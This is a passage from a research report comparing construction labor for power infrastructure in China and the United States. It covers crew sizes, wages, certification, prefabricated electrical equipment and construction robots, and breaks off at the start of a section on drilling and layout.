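China's statistics bureau, 国家统计局 (2026), counted 301 million rural migrant workers in 2025. About 42 million worked in construction, roughly 50 times the number of electricians in the United States. Most of them worked on things other than power projects. Migrants in construction earned an average of 5,880 yuan a month, or about $870, which is 15% more than those in manufacturing. The median American electrician earns six times as much. At Chinese wages, a contractor can afford to keep extra people on site to avoid holding up expensive equipment.

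Migrant workers' hours are long, but no longer than those of the union electricians building data centers in Columbus, Ohio. In the bureau's 2015 survey, migrants working away from home averaged 25 days a month and almost nine hours a day, or about 50 hours a week. In summer, some Chinese sites split the day to avoid the heat. *高温下的劳动者* (袁, 马 and 卢, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 workers at a power plant in Shandong started at 4:30 a.m. and moved indoors to weld pipe and install equipment once it got hot.

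A Chinese electrician needs a special-operations certificate, which local emergency management authorities issue. Low-voltage work, high-voltage work, cables, relay protection and electrical testing each have their own certificate. Candidates must be at least 18, have finished junior middle school, take a short course, and pass a written and a practical test. The certificate lasts six years, with a review after three.

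A recruit can therefore qualify for one kind of task without the years of experience an American journeyman's license usually requires. The certificate covers safe working practice rather than a whole trade, so contractors still need experienced technicians to lead crews.

### Building a line in many places at once

Hami–Chongqing, an 800-kilovolt direct-current line, runs 2,260 km from Xinjiang to southwest China. Work started in August 2023, and the line began carrying power in June 2025. The state broadcaster's website, 央视网, called the 22-month construction time a national record for lines of more than 2,000 km. According to Xinhua's *Hami-Chongqing ±800 kilovolt UHV DC power transmission project enters final construction period* (2025), technicians began testing the Xinjiang converter station in March 2025, so this final stage took less than three months.

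The contractors on each stretch worked at a more ordinary pace. One took about 13 months to build a stretch that crosses some 110 km (68 miles) of uninhabited land in Gansu, or about five miles a month. Boardman to Hemingway, the American line described earlier, needs the same pace on each of its two 150-mile stretches to finish in 30 months.

Progress was slower in the mountains. One contractor on the Gansu–Zhejiang line, which is 2,370 km long and still under construction, took 431 days to build 63 km with 124 towers, or about 4.4 km a month (刘 and 徐, 2026, *甘肃—浙江特高压直流工程（陕1标）全线贯通*). If every contractor had a stretch of 60 to 110 km, a line like Hami–Chongqing would have 20 to 40 stretches being built at once.

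The Shaanxi section of the Gansu–Zhejiang line is 486 km long, almost the same length as Boardman to Hemingway. Crews finished its foundations, towers and wires in 15 months, according to *甘肃—浙江±800千伏特高压直流输电线路工程（陕西段）全线贯通* (肖 and 柴, 2026). The entire route is mountainous, and the construction period included 70 days of autumn rain. Boardman to Hemingway is expected to take twice as long.

The section's total workforce isn't public, but we can make a rough estimate from the American project, where 400 people working for 30 months supply 1,000 person-years of labor. Doing the same work in 15 months would take 800 people, or 640 if they worked 50 hours a week instead of 40. In October 2026, more than 700 builders with 46 machines were stringing wire and doing related work on the line's Anhui section, according to *8万余人在岗 国家电网员工坚守国庆保电一线* (戴, 2026). This suggests that China may use about as much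 labor per mile as the United States, but over less time.

Some projects have smaller crews. The same article reports 3,343 workers on 119 projects in Jiangsu province over the October holiday, an average of 28 per project.

State Grid also uses large crews for maintenance. Nearly 900 people overhauled a 1,100-kilovolt line between October 17 and November 3, 2026, with different specialists working at many points at once, according to 新华网's *准东—皖南±1100千伏特高压直流输电工程完成年度检修* (2026). A crew this large is worth the expense because it shortens the time a major line is out of service.

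### A converter station

The Chongqing–Guizhou converter station will link the State Grid and Southern Grid networks. Construction began in 2025, and State Grid expects to finish in June 2027. Nearly 1,000 people were working there during the October 2026 holiday, when the station was just over half complete. Longhorn Station in Oregon, an ordinary substation with far less equipment, was expected to peak at 42 workers.

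The high-voltage switchgear arrives from the factory in 484 sealed units, which crews must connect at 1,028 joints. Dust inside the metal casing can cause an electrical fault, so crews assemble the units inside two layers of enclosure, putting on clean suits and passing through an air shower before they enter. They use four indoor cranes, while sensors track dust, temperature and humidity (雍, 林 and colleagues, 2026, *国庆坚守，西南首座柔性直流背靠背换流站建设跑出“加速度”*).

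Manufacturers can also supply scarce specialists. The switchgear maker Pinggao installed and tested its own equipment at the Gansu end of the Gansu–Zhejiang line. The 28 sets passed their tests and a 72-hour live trial in October 2026, according to *武威±800千伏换流站顺利完成安装调试* (李 and 孟, 2026). The project gets workers who already know the equipment, but the manufacturer needs enough of them for every site.

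### Reactors

Despite large crews and low wages, China's first AP1000 reactor, Sanmen 1, took almost nine and a half years to go from first concrete in 2009 to commercial service in 2018. Vogtle Unit 3, which has the same design, took a little over ten. Design changes and coolant pump problems were major causes of delay at Sanmen.

China has been much faster with the Hualong One, a reactor of its own design. The first, Fuqing 5, took about five years and eight months to build, and Zhangzhou 1 took a little over five years. Chinese builders can keep experienced crews together because they start new reactors regularly. The government approved another eight in July 2026. Chinese owners don't publish labor hours in the detail that Georgia's regulators required, so it is unclear how much of the difference in speed comes from higher productivity and how much from larger crews.

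### Which causes the evidence supports

| Possible cause | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| More workers at once | Many stretches under construction together; over 700 people on one provincial section | Strong |
| Repeated projects | 43 ultra-high-voltage projects finished and 15 under construction | Fairly strong |
| Quick land and permit decisions | Hami–Chongqing started a month after approval | Strong for the time before construction |
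| Standard designs | Shared designs for lines and stations, but no published labor savings | Plausible |
| Longer shifts | About 50 hours a week, plus holiday work | Weak, since American crews also work long weeks |
| Prefabrication | Factory-sealed switchgear, but over 1,000 joints to make on site | Modest |
| Machines | Cranes, cableways and tracked vehicles, but still hundreds of workers | Modest |

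State Grid started its first ultra-high-voltage line in 2006 and had finished 43 such projects by June 2026, according to 国家电网's *从山西出发，我国特高压20年了，发生了哪些故事？* (2026). Another 15 were under construction, according to 第一财经's *国家电网公司上半年各级电网建设加力提速* (2026), so experienced crews can move from one project to the next. The Gansu–Zhejiang line, the first of its kind to use a newer type of converter at both ends, will take at least 29 months, compared with 22 for Hami–Chongqing. This is some evidence that familiarity speeds up construction, though terrain could also explain some of the difference.

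Before construction starts, permits make the biggest difference to a project's speed. Idaho Power proposed the Boardman to Hemingway line in 2007, and work began in 2025. China's central government approved the Hami–Chongqing line in July 2023, although planning had begun earlier. The Communist Party secretaries of Xinjiang and Chongqing both attended the start of construction that August (王, 2023). This political support gave local officials good reason to settle land disputes quickly. Early access to land also lets contractors start work on many stretches at once.

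The steady flow of work should continue. State Grid plans to have more ultra-high-voltage construction under way in 2026–2030 than in the previous ten years combined, according to 新华网's *国家电网全力推进“十五五”特高压高质量建设* (2026). The company also plans to reuse and refine its standard designs and to evaluate contractors throughout each project.

### Machines and robots

The number of machines depends on the stage of work. Early groundworks on a link between Hainan and Guangdong had 38 machines for 70 workers, while a converter project linking Hunan and Guizhou had about 50 for nearly 700, according to *节日我在岗丨南网超高压公司重点工程建设不停工* (李 and 杨, 2026). In the Shaanxi mountains, a contractor used 58 cargo cableways to carry materials to the towers, so it didn't have to cut new roads. Tracked vehicles and long temporary bridges kept supplies moving during the rainy season.

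State Grid's robots mostly inspect and maintain existing lines. Drones carry de-icing robots up to frozen wires, and the company is trying to expand its use of robots that work on live lines. The company says digital tools have saved more than 830,000 hours of work, or about 415 person-years, which is small for a company with more than a million employees.

In November 2026, workers wore exoskeletons for the first time to inspect a power line about 370 meters above the Yangtze River. Global Times' *Chinese power workers wear exoskeletons to inspect the world's tallest electricity transmission* (2026) reported that the 2.5-kilogram suits reduced the load on leg muscles by up to 40%. The suits make the four-hour walk along the wires easier, but the inspection still requires skilled workers.

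### An aging workforce and its safety record

Across all industries, the average migrant worker was 43.3 years old in 2025, the oldest since records began in 2008, and a record 32% were over 50, according to Caixin's *China’s Rural Migrant Workers Age as Shift to Services Weighs on Pay* (2026). Aging matters particularly in construction because Shanghai and some other cities bar men over 60 from building sites.

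Caixin's *As China’s Rural Migrants Leave Construction, Those Who Stay Are Earning More* (2025) reported that the share of migrant workers employed in construction fell from 19% in 2021 to 14.3% in 2024. It fell again to 13.8% in 2025. Construction lost about 14 million migrant workers over those four years, mostly because of the property slump, which probably made it easier for grid companies to hire laborers. Average pay for migrants in construction rose 2.4% in 2025, almost the same as for migrants overall, so there is no sign of a general shortage. But a laid-off bricklayer can't do a relay technician's job, and there may be too few young recruits to replace today's older workers when they retire.

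State Grid reported no accidents in 2025 in the official category that starts at three deaths, though accidents that killed one or two people could still have occurred. China's National Bureau of Statistics (国家统计局) reported a national rate of 1.04 workplace deaths per 100,000 employees in industry and commerce. The American rate for all workers is more than three times as high, which suggests that the two countries count differently or that Chinese employers underreport deaths.

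The worst recent accident in Chinese power construction happened after the builders sped up the schedule. In November 2016, a cooling tower under construction at a power plant in Jiangxi collapsed and killed 73 people. Workers had removed the molds before the concrete was strong enough to carry the load. An Energy China subsidiary was the general contractor, and a smaller firm was building the tower.

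### What other countries could copy

Within a year or two, other countries could adopt cableways, enclosed assembly rooms for switchgear, and installation by the manufacturer. Standard designs would take longer because utilities would have to agree on them, but they don't require more workers. A utility could also plan several lines in sequence and keep the same crews throughout.

American states could copy China's narrow certificates by letting people qualify for one electrical task at a time. This would help data center construction more than power line construction, because state licensing is seldom an obstacle to power line work.

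Larger crews could speed up a few urgent projects. Building the Boardman to Hemingway line in 15 months would take roughly 400 more people than are working on it now, which is possible for one project. But if those people came from other American lines, the country would build no more miles of line a year. China can build many long lines at once because it has far more construction workers, and the United States couldn't match that within a few years.

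## How much site work can factory-built substations and power modules remove?

American builders can also get by with fewer people on site if they do more of the work in factories. Factory-built electrical rooms and cable assemblies could remove perhaps 30% to 50% of electricians' site hours on a data center, but very little of the work on a long power line. Most of those hours would move to factories, which still helps because people with less training can do much of the work there.

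### The main products

A power skid is electrical equipment mounted and wired on one frame in a factory. Under the definitions in *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), a skid becomes a module once it has walls and a roof. An e-house is a transportable building, usually larger, that arrives with its switchgear and controls already installed. North American engineers often call it a power distribution center, according to *Design and application of e-houses in petrochemical plants* (Wang, 2026).

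A modular substation includes the transformer and outdoor equipment, which arrive in large sections. A mobile substation carries them on trailers, so a utility can use it in an emergency or until a permanent station is ready. Gas-insulated switchgear encloses its live parts in sealed metal housings filled with insulating gas. It takes up much less room than air-insulated equipment, so manufacturers can ship more of it already assembled. Pre-terminated cable comes cut to length with plugs attached, which lets an electrician connect many conductors at once.

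| Product | Factory work | Site work |
|---|---|---|
| Power skid | Mounting, internal wiring, unit tests | Foundation, lifting, cables in and out, system tests |
| E-house | Building, lighting, cooling, switchgear, relay panels, wiring between them, functional tests | Piers, crane lift, grounding, outside cables, final tests |
| Modular or mobile substation | Fitting equipment to frames or trailers, wiring, unit tests | Grading, grounding, connection to the lines, final tests |
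| Gas-insulated switchgear | Assembly and high-voltage tests of sealed sections | Joining sections, adding gas, repeat high-voltage test |
| Pre-terminated cable | Cutting, fitting plugs, continuity tests | Laying cable, plugging in, checks |

A factory-built enclosure doesn't necessarily save much wiring work on site. The Irish utility ESB Networks found that traditional control and alarm panels saved none, even in its modular substations, according to T&D World's *ESB Accelerates Network Reinforcement*. The utility reduced this work by switching to fiber-optic controls.

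### One set of e-houses, from design to connection

Wang, an engineer at the contractor CTCI, describes three e-houses at a new petrochemical plant in India that had a tight schedule and few skilled technicians nearby. The plant's electrical load is about 5 megavolt-amperes, roughly what a 5-megawatt data center would draw.

| Stage | E-houses | Conventional substation |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers choose all equipment before fabrication | Some choices can wait until the building is up |
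| Building and installation | 45 days in the factory, including internal cabling and tests | Crews put up the building, then install equipment as it arrives |
| Site work | 15 days for piers, one crane lift per house, and outside cables | Months |
| Total time | At least 90 days less | Project team's estimate |

Crews can pour the piers while factory workers build the houses. If the factory and site periods had instead run one after the other, the conventional substation would have taken at least 150 days. The 45 days don't include design or the manufacture of the switchgear and transformers, which can take much longer. Nobody built the conventional version, so the saving depends on the project team's estimate.

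Duke Power, an American utility, had a similar experience with a factory-built control house, the building that holds a substation's relay panels. *Proven Drop-In Control House Turnkey Solution* (McDermott, Dolezilek and Tibbals, 2010) describes the upgrade of Duke's Belmont Tie substation. Duke ordered seven control houses in May 2000. The first reached Belmont Tie in November and was in service by December. The yard equipment was already there, so a new substation would have taken longer.

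In earlier upgrades, Duke's staff had tested the panels in a laboratory, taken them apart and tested them again on site. At Belmont Tie, the factory tests covered all the wiring from the relays to a termination box, so the site crew didn't repeat them. The crew still had to connect the yard cables and commission the station. Duke could also have one house tested at the factory while a crew commissioned another. McDermott and colleagues expected this to allow 9 to 11 upgrades a year and wrote that Duke lacked the resources to do 11 a year the old way.

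### Hours on site and in the factory

The most detailed comparison of hours comes from a manufacturer. Wunderlich-Malec's *Electric Power Distribution Modular Solutions Reduce Costs & Schedules* (2025) estimates the work for a 16-by-50-foot control house with 20 relay and control cabinets.

| Task | Site-built, hours | Factory-built, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Building the enclosure | 720 | 708 |
| Lighting, cable trays and other fittings | 480 | 432 |
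| Installing control and communications cabinets | 448 | 0 |
| Installing power supply equipment | 320 | 288 |
| Pulling and connecting cable | 1,400 | 1,260 |
| Programming and testing relays and controls | 640 | 480 |
| Functional tests | 640 | 480 |
| Total | 4,648 | 3,648 |

The total falls by 22%, but the true saving is probably smaller. The savings are exactly 10% on three of the tasks and 25% on all the testing, so they look more like assumptions than figures taken from time sheets. The factory-built total also leaves out the factory labor needed to install the cabinets. Adding 403 hours for that, 10% less than on site, would reduce the overall saving to 13%. The cables between the yard and the house are missing from the factory-built column too.

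A factory-built house moves far more of the work off site. Wunderlich-Malec allows $65,000 for shipping, lifting, assembling and reconnecting the house. If all of that went to site labor at $105 an hour, it would pay for about 620 hours. The yard cables might take another 700 hours, half of what cable work takes in the site-built version. About 1,300 hours, or 28% of the original total, would then remain on site, plus any tests that crews have to repeat there.

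The contractor Mortenson studied a much larger project, a 360-bed hospital in Denver, in *Prefabrication Benefits & Drivers for Successful Implementation* (2014). Prefabricating bathrooms, wall panels, patient-room headwalls and racks for the corridor ceilings moved about 150,500 hours of work off site. Total labor fell by 29,500 hours, so each hour of work removed from the site required roughly 0.8 hours elsewhere. Direct costs were 6% higher, as Antillón, Morris and Gregor (2014) also report in *A Value-Based Cost-Benefit Analysis of Prefabrication Processes in the Healthcare Sector*.

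The ceiling racks are the closest match to data center work because they combined pipe and air ducts with electrical conduit and cable trays. They moved 24,000 hours of work off site but increased total labor by 4,700 hours, so each hour removed from the site required about 1.2 hours elsewhere. They also cost 21.7% more than building in place. Mortenson still considered them worthwhile because they shortened the schedule and made the corridors less crowded.

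| Project | Work moved off site | Total hours | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control house (Wunderlich-Malec, manufacturer) | About 70%, after the adjustments above | 13% to 22% lower | 83 working days instead of 99 |
| Hospital, all prefabrication (Mortenson, contractor) | 150,500 hours | 29,500 lower | 72 working days shorter |
| Hospital ceiling racks (Mortenson, contractor) | 24,000 hours | 4,700 higher | 20 working days shorter |
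| Indian e-houses (Wang, contractor) | About 80%, as a general figure for e-houses | No figure | At least 90 days shorter |
| Data center power rooms (Bontigui and colleagues, analysts) | No figure | No figure | 13 months instead of 16.7 |

### Why factory hours go further

Christman's *Contractors Are Embracing Prefab as a Business Strategy* cites research for ELECTRI, an electrical contractors' foundation, that put labor productivity at 70% to 80% in prefabrication shops and 45% to 60% in the field. If those percentages measure the share of time spent on useful work, a job that takes 100 hours in the field would take about 70 in a shop. This estimate is more optimistic than Mortenson's overall result.

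Shop workers don't lose time to bad weather, and other trades rarely interrupt them, according to EC&M's *Maximizing the Benefits of Prefabrication in Electrical Contracting*. Their tools and materials are also close at hand. Crews in Denver used jigs, which hold parts in position so that workers don't have to measure each one again. They assembled wall panels on raised tables instead of working on the outside of the building. Repetition also helps because someone who wires the same panel a hundred times learns where mistakes happen.

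Much of the cost saving comes from lower hourly rates. Wunderlich-Malec charges $55 an hour for craft labor in the factory, compared with $105 on site. Before subtracting the extra costs of shipping and connection, fewer hours account for 29% of its estimated savings, lower hourly rates for 34%, and avoided travel allowances for 37%. Nimmo and Ford found a similar pattern on a small job with 5% prefabrication, where productivity rose by 1% and the average wage rate fell by 1.9%.

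Factory pay is lower partly because of location and partly because the jobs are narrower. New assemblers can learn these jobs quickly, so a factory can add workers faster than a contractor can add licensed electricians. A factory has much less scope to replace testers with quickly trained workers. Wunderlich-Malec's estimate includes 960 hours of factory testing, at $175 an hour compared with $200 on site, and assigns the factory relay and functional tests to senior commissioning engineers.

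### What keeps work on site

**Transport.** The largest of the Indian e-houses was 25.5 meters long and 5.45 meters wide, and weighed 78 metric tons. Without a special permit, a loaded truck in the United States can generally be up to 2.6 meters wide and weigh up to 36 metric tons. Manufacturers can split a large e-house into sections, but crews then have to reconnect and retest it on site.

Engineers must settle the design before fabrication starts, and Wang warns that late changes are costly. This matters for AI data centers because their equipment changes quickly. The chipmaker Nvidia says its next generation of server racks will need 800-volt direct current as soon as 2027, according to Construction Dive, and a power module built for today's racks might not suit them. But the manufacturer Flex argues that modules make such changes easier, because an owner can replace a module outside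 the building but can't easily move conduit set in concrete.

Crews still have to prepare the ground, lift the equipment, connect outside cables and run the site tests described earlier. Bontigui and colleagues conclude that grading and foundations can't move to a factory.

The National Electrical Code generally lets local inspectors accept the internal wiring of factory-built equipment if a recognized laboratory has listed the equipment, meaning that the laboratory has tested the design and makes follow-up checks at the factory. The inspector then looks for damage or alterations and checks the site connections. A custom e-house may contain listed switchgear without being listed as a whole, in which case the inspector may ask for a separate evaluation.

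Many states also approve factory-built buildings through inspections at the factory. The manufacturer Panel Built has supplied e-houses in all 50 states and adapts them to state and local building codes. The electrical code doesn't apply to most substations that utilities own and control, so a utility can decide which factory tests to accept.

State electrical licenses generally cover installation, so factory workers usually don't need a license. EC&M's *The Evolution of Prefabrication in the Electrical Construction Industry* (2023) reports that electricians on site may worry about being responsible, under their license, for wiring that someone else did. A 2022 standard from the National Electrical Contractors Association addresses this with procedures for checking, labeling and installing prefabricated assemblies.

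**Union agreements.** *Modeling and Likelihood Prediction of Prefabrication Feasibility for Electrical Construction Firms* found that union resistance, labor costs and coordination with suppliers significantly affected whether prefabrication was feasible. Union contracts can also restrict prefabrication. In 1967, the US Supreme Court upheld an agreement that let carpenters refuse to hang doors already cut to fit at a factory, because it protected work they had traditionally done on site. Electrical unions have less reason to object when their own members staff the contractor's prefabrication shop.

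### Data centers in 2025 and 2026

Bontigui and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that some form of factory-built power skid is now standard for every operator of large data centers. They track more than 1,000 sites, with over 61 gigawatts of capacity, that use some prefabrication. They estimate that building the power rooms in a factory cuts the time for mechanical and electrical installation from 5.5 months to 2.5.

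Amazon is prefabricating the inside of the data hall, which cuts the wait to install servers from months to weeks. Meta's fabric-covered halls in Ohio shorten the work on the building itself, but crews still have to install and test the power and cooling systems.

Manufacturers make larger claims. Flex says its modules reduce on-site testing and cabling by 70% and project time by 30%. Schneider Electric's *Compass Datacenters Key Figures* claims 60% less labor for power connections at the developer Compass. Both companies sell the equipment, and none of these figures covers all of electricians' work on site.

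Compass has also reserved factory capacity years ahead. World Oil's *Siemens, Compass sign multi-year agreement for custom integrated data delivery unit* (2024) reported that Siemens would deliver up to 1,500 skids over five years. Each skid combines gas-insulated switchgear and a transformer, according to Siemens' *Chapter One*. An agreement like this gives a manufacturer enough certainty to hire and train people to make the same product repeatedly.

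Data center purchases of electrical equipment have risen 80% since 2025, according to the supplier Hubbell (Penrod, 2026). Schneider Electric introduced power modules of 2 to 2.5 megawatts in September 2026 and claims that its standard designs can cut deployment time to as little as six months. But factory crews can't finish a module until its breakers and transformer arrive, so a shortage of those parts delays both factory-built and site-built projects.

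Manufacturers have been expanding. In March 2025, Siemens announced $285 million for electrical equipment factories in Texas and California, with more than 900 jobs, and Schneider Electric announced more than $700 million of US investment through 2027. Eaton bought Fibrebond, a Louisiana maker of modular power enclosures, for $1.4 billion that year. Taiwanese equipment makers are also moving into modular data center systems, according to *AI data centers drive Taiwan's electrical firms into modular, EPC markets* (Tu, 2026). Importing finished modules would reduce the need for American factory labor as well as site labor.

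The number of factory workers needed looks manageable. By the earlier estimates, building 50 gigawatts of data centers over five years would occupy an average of 9,000 to 25,000 electricians. If 40% of their hours moved to factories, and each hour of site work took 0.8 hours there, the factories would need about 3,000 to 8,000 workers. Most could be assemblers, but the factories would also have to hire some experienced panel builders and testers, often from the same places where contractors and utilities hire. Vogtle's module factory showed that good management matters as much as headcount.

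Contractors' past forecasts for prefabrication are a reason for caution. The National Society of Professional Engineers reported that surveyed contractors spent 20% of their labor hours on prefabrication in 2016 and hoped to reach almost 40% within five years. FMI's *2024 Labor Productivity Study Part 2* (2024) put the share at 16%, and BD+C's *Contractors expect to spend more time on prefabrication, according to FMI study* (2024) put it at 18%. Contractors again expected it to roughly double in five years, to 34%. The surveys may have covered different kinds of firms, but they don't show the growth that contractors had predicted.

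### How much could move

The ranges below are rough estimates of how much work could move off site. The baseline is building everything in place, except for gas plants, where it is today's practice.

| Project | Site hours that could move | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial substation in e-houses | 60% to 80% | Moderate |
| Data center, electricians' hours only | 30% to 50% | Low to moderate |
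| Utility substation with a factory-built control house | 15% to 35% | Low |
| Gas plant, beyond today's practice | 5% to 10% | Low |
| Transmission line | Under 10% | Fairly high |

For data centers, the lower figure of 30% assumes that power rooms take up half of electricians' hours and that factories can remove 60% of that work, which is close to the reduction in installation time that Bontigui and colleagues estimate. The higher figure of 50% assumes that prefabricated racks and cable kits also remove 40% of the work outside the power rooms. EC&M estimates that more than half of electrical work could leave the site, but 82% of the contractors in the focus group it cites were prefabricating less than 10%. Electricians account for 30% to 40% of construction hours at a data center, according to Bontigui and colleagues, so moving 30% to 50% of their work to factories would remove 9% to 20%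 of all site labor.

The utility substation estimate assumes that the control house accounts for 20% to 40% of site hours and that 70% to 85% of its work can move to a factory. Gas-insulated switchgear could raise the total, but it costs more to buy. Gas plants already receive their turbines and boiler sections from factories. If electrical work is a fifth of the remaining site hours, moving a quarter to half of it to a factory would save 5% to 10% of those hours.

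Prefabrication can remove the least site work from transmission lines because crews have to build roads, foundations and towers at hundreds of sites. Tubular steel poles, which arrive in a few large pieces, would avoid much of the bolting that lattice towers need. But they are heavier to transport and don't reduce the work of stringing wire.

Data center builders have already made some of these savings. If the earlier labor estimates come from sites that use power skids, such as recent hyperscale projects, subtracting another 30% to 50% would count some of the savings twice.

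## Which construction tasks can robots do on power projects today?

Robots can do some of the work that must be done on site, mostly heavy, repetitive outdoor tasks. By late 2026, contractors were using them commercially to drive piles and place panels on solar farms, to dig, and to pull the first rope along new power lines. Electricians and relay technicians still did nearly all the wiring and testing.

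Most published speeds come from the robots' manufacturers, and there is little independent data to check them against. NLR, the national laboratory behind the JEDI models, tried to measure how long electricians take to install solar plants of different sizes. Its report, *Solar Design/Install Labor Quantification*, explains that the project failed because the partner couldn't collect the data.

### Driving solar piles

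Solar panels stand on steel piles, which workers must drive into the ground within millimeters of the planned position, according to *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025). The San Francisco company Built Robotics automates this with a modified Caterpillar excavator. The machine holds up to 224 piles and vibrates them into the ground with a hammer, according to the company's *Technical Specifications* (2026). It also surveys each position and records the result. ENR's *Blattner Picks Autonomous Pile Drivers From Built Robotics for Solar Projects* describes projects where one excavator holds the pile in place while another drives it. People load the piles, refuel the machines and set up the software.

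Built Robotics claimed that its machine could install 300 piles a day with two people, compared with 100 for a conventional team, pv magazine (2023) reported. But in a trial at Goorambat East, a 250-megawatt solar farm in Australia, the prototype installed 120 piles a day while human crews averaged more than 250, Bastien Sauvet, project director for the contractor Bouygues, said in Renew Economy's *Robots are coming!* The machines installed 1,700 piles between February and mid-April. At 120 a day, that is about 14 days of work, so they must have spent much of the trial idle or running more slowly.

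Sauvet was more positive later. Renew Economy's *Future of solar* quotes him as saying that all three robots tested at the site, one for piles and two for panels, had reached speeds comparable to manual teams. That still falls well short of the 82% cut in piling time forecast before the trial (Austrade, *Built Robotics receives million-dollar funding for Australian robotics project*).

A robot's speed advantage depends on which crew it is compared with. A machine that installs 300 piles a day is three times as fast as Built Robotics' conventional team but only 20% faster than Sauvet's crews. The two crews' rates may reflect different soils, piles and crew sizes.

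Robots can also work at night. Built Robotics' chief executive told ENR that on some projects the machines had run around the clock and done 2.5 times as much in a week as traditional methods. They were probably slower per hour than a crew, because running all 168 hours in a week would give them 3.4 times the hours of a crew working 50. The higher weekly output would still help a developer in a hurry.

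The solar contractor Blattner had used the machines on five projects by September 2025, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Blattner and Built Robotics Announce Contract to Improve Safety in Solar Construction* (2025). Mortenson uses a robot to distribute piles and a semi-automated machine to drive them on its American projects, as PV Tech's *Mortenson deploys robotic pile distribution system to speed up solar project construction* reports.

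### Placing solar panels

Solar panels can weigh 75 to 100 pounds, and crews lift hundreds of them a day. Maximo, a robot that the American utility AES developed, lifts each panel and sets it on the tracker, the steel frame that turns to follow the sun. In March 2026, four of these robots finished installing 100 megawatts of panels at Bellefield, a 1-gigawatt solar complex in California. According to company figures in PV Tech's *You're going to see a lot more of these* (2026), each robot places 400 to 500 panels per shift, and crews working with them install as many as 24 panels per person per hour, nearly twice the usual rate in the region.

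Terabase, another California company, sets up a small factory on the solar farm. Robots join panels to steel tubes, cameras inspect the assemblies, and driverless vehicles carry them to their places in the field. Workers unload them and fit them to the mounts by hand. The company told pv magazine (2026) that one production line could supply 20 megawatts a week if it ran continuously. But the first version of the system had installed only 40 megawatts in total, and only two factories of the new version were available in April 2026, with a third due by the end of the year. Terabase plans to automate the final fitting in 2027.

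Charge Robotics also uses a portable factory, which makes 40-foot sections of solar farm that weigh about 800 pounds each. A robotic vehicle then takes them to their final location. According to MIT News, the company says this automates all the mechanical work except pile driving. The Portuguese energy company EDP has tested a similar system called Hyperflex, which assembles tracker sections up to 12 meters long, according to IFR's *Revolutionizing Solar Farm Construction* (2026).

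The electrical contractor Rosendin has its own robot for placing solar panels. In a Texas demonstration, it let two people work three times as fast as a manual crew of three or four, according to *Autonomous Robots Install Solar Panels 3 Times Faster*. Skilled workers still guided the panels, fastened them and made the electrical connections.

Several newer companies are entering the market. Gritt makes robots that attach to ordinary construction machines and claims that they place solar panels four times faster (Popa, 2026). It has signed up two large contractors, Burns & McDonnell in August 2026 (Ojha, 2026) and MasTec in November (Thibault, 2026). In China, TrinaTracker launched a panel-installing robot in September (Renewable Energy Magazine, 2026). Beijing Relu Robotics says its nine-ton Bison robot is working on a solar plant in Algeria (*AI-powered 9-ton tracked robot for large-scale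 PV construction*, 2026).

### How much labor a panel robot saves

The trial at Goorambat East also included a panel robot from the American company Luminous. A worker unpacks the panels, the robot places them, and two people fasten them and tighten the bolts. *Rise of the robots* (Hava, 2026) cites Luminous as saying that a manual crew of six places 600 to 700 panels per shift, or about 108 per person. The robot places about 450 with a crew of two, or 225 per person, roughly double the manual rate.

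Luminous claims a larger gain of 3.3 times in panels per person per hour, measured toward the end of the trial, when the robot was placing 75 an hour. At that speed, 450 panels take six hours, so the claim probably leaves out time when the robot wasn't placing panels. Luminous also sends a technician with each robot, and counting the technician lowers output to 150 panels per person, about 40% more than the manual crew.

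The farm has 500,000 panels, or 2,000 per megawatt. The example below assumes eight-hour shifts, a total of 1,000 hours of site work per megawatt, and a split of hours among the other tasks. The 1,000-hour total is probably too low, which would make the robot's saving look larger than it is.

| Site hours per megawatt | Manual crew | Robot and two workers | Robot, two workers and a technician |
|---|---|---|---|
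| Placing and fastening panels | 150 | 70 | 105 |
| Wiring and testing | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| Piles, trackers, roads and other work | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 920 | 955 |

Doubling each panel worker's output therefore cuts total site labor by about 8%, or 4.5% counting the technician. Even a robot that needed no helpers would save only 15%. The cost savings also look modest. The Australian Renewable Energy Agency, which helped pay for the trial, hopes the robot will make installation 3.5 times as efficient but expects it to lower the cost of solar energy by 6.2% at most (ARENA). Hava reports that installing panels with the robot has so far cost about the same as doing it by hand.

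Few of the hours the robots save would have been worked by the scarcest workers. Much of Australia's panel installation workforce is backpackers, according to Hava, and it is hard to find enough who will stay at a remote site for six months. In the United States, some electricians also place panels, and the robots could free them for wiring.

### Power lines, trenches and cable

Drones can thread the first light rope along a new power line, a job that helicopters often do. Infravision's drone, which works with a winch on the ground, is faster and cheaper than a helicopter, according to Energy Central's *Infravision closed a $91M Series B to scale its transmission drones*. The article lists the utilities PG&E, BC Hydro and Hydro One among Infravision's customers.

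Line-stringing robots are among the most widely used robots in power construction. In 2026, Infravision reported more than 2,000 miles of line installed and a backlog of over 50,000 miles. It also said it had strung more miles in the United States in the first quarter than in all of 2025. A "mile of line" could mean a mile of route or a mile of individual wire, so these totals are hard to compare with utilities' construction plans.

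The drone saves less labor than one might expect from the mileage. Infravision's *Low Impact Power Line Stringing* describes separate crews for the first ropes and for the wire, and lineworkers still have to splice, tension and clamp the wire. In Idaho Power's plan for the northern stretch of Boardman to Hemingway, stringing takes 29 of the 139 people who build the line itself. If drones removed a third of the stringing work, the line would need about 7% fewer of these workers. Drones do little to help the 81 people who assemble and set the towers.

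Robotic arms can also help crews work on energized lines. A common type sits on a truck's boom and holds live wires out of the way while lineworkers replace a pole. Quanta Services, a large American contractor, has used such arms for years. The arms keep workers farther from live wires and can avoid an outage, but they don't make the crew much smaller. In China, State Grid is buying robots on a larger scale, mainly for inspection and maintenance.

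The closest commercial product for trenching is the autonomous excavator. Bedrock Robotics fits sensors and controls to ordinary excavators, and by August 2026 some of them were digging without an operator on American infrastructure projects, according to *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (Obando, 2026). People also have to locate buried pipes, support the sides of a cable trench and prepare the bottom so that sharp stones can't damage the cable.

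Pulling cable is already partly mechanized. A motorized winch supplies the force, while workers feed the cable, apply lubricant and watch the tension, because pulling too hard or around too tight a bend can damage the insulation. A robot that replaced the winch operator would reduce by one person a crew spread along the whole route.

### Drilling and layout inside buildings

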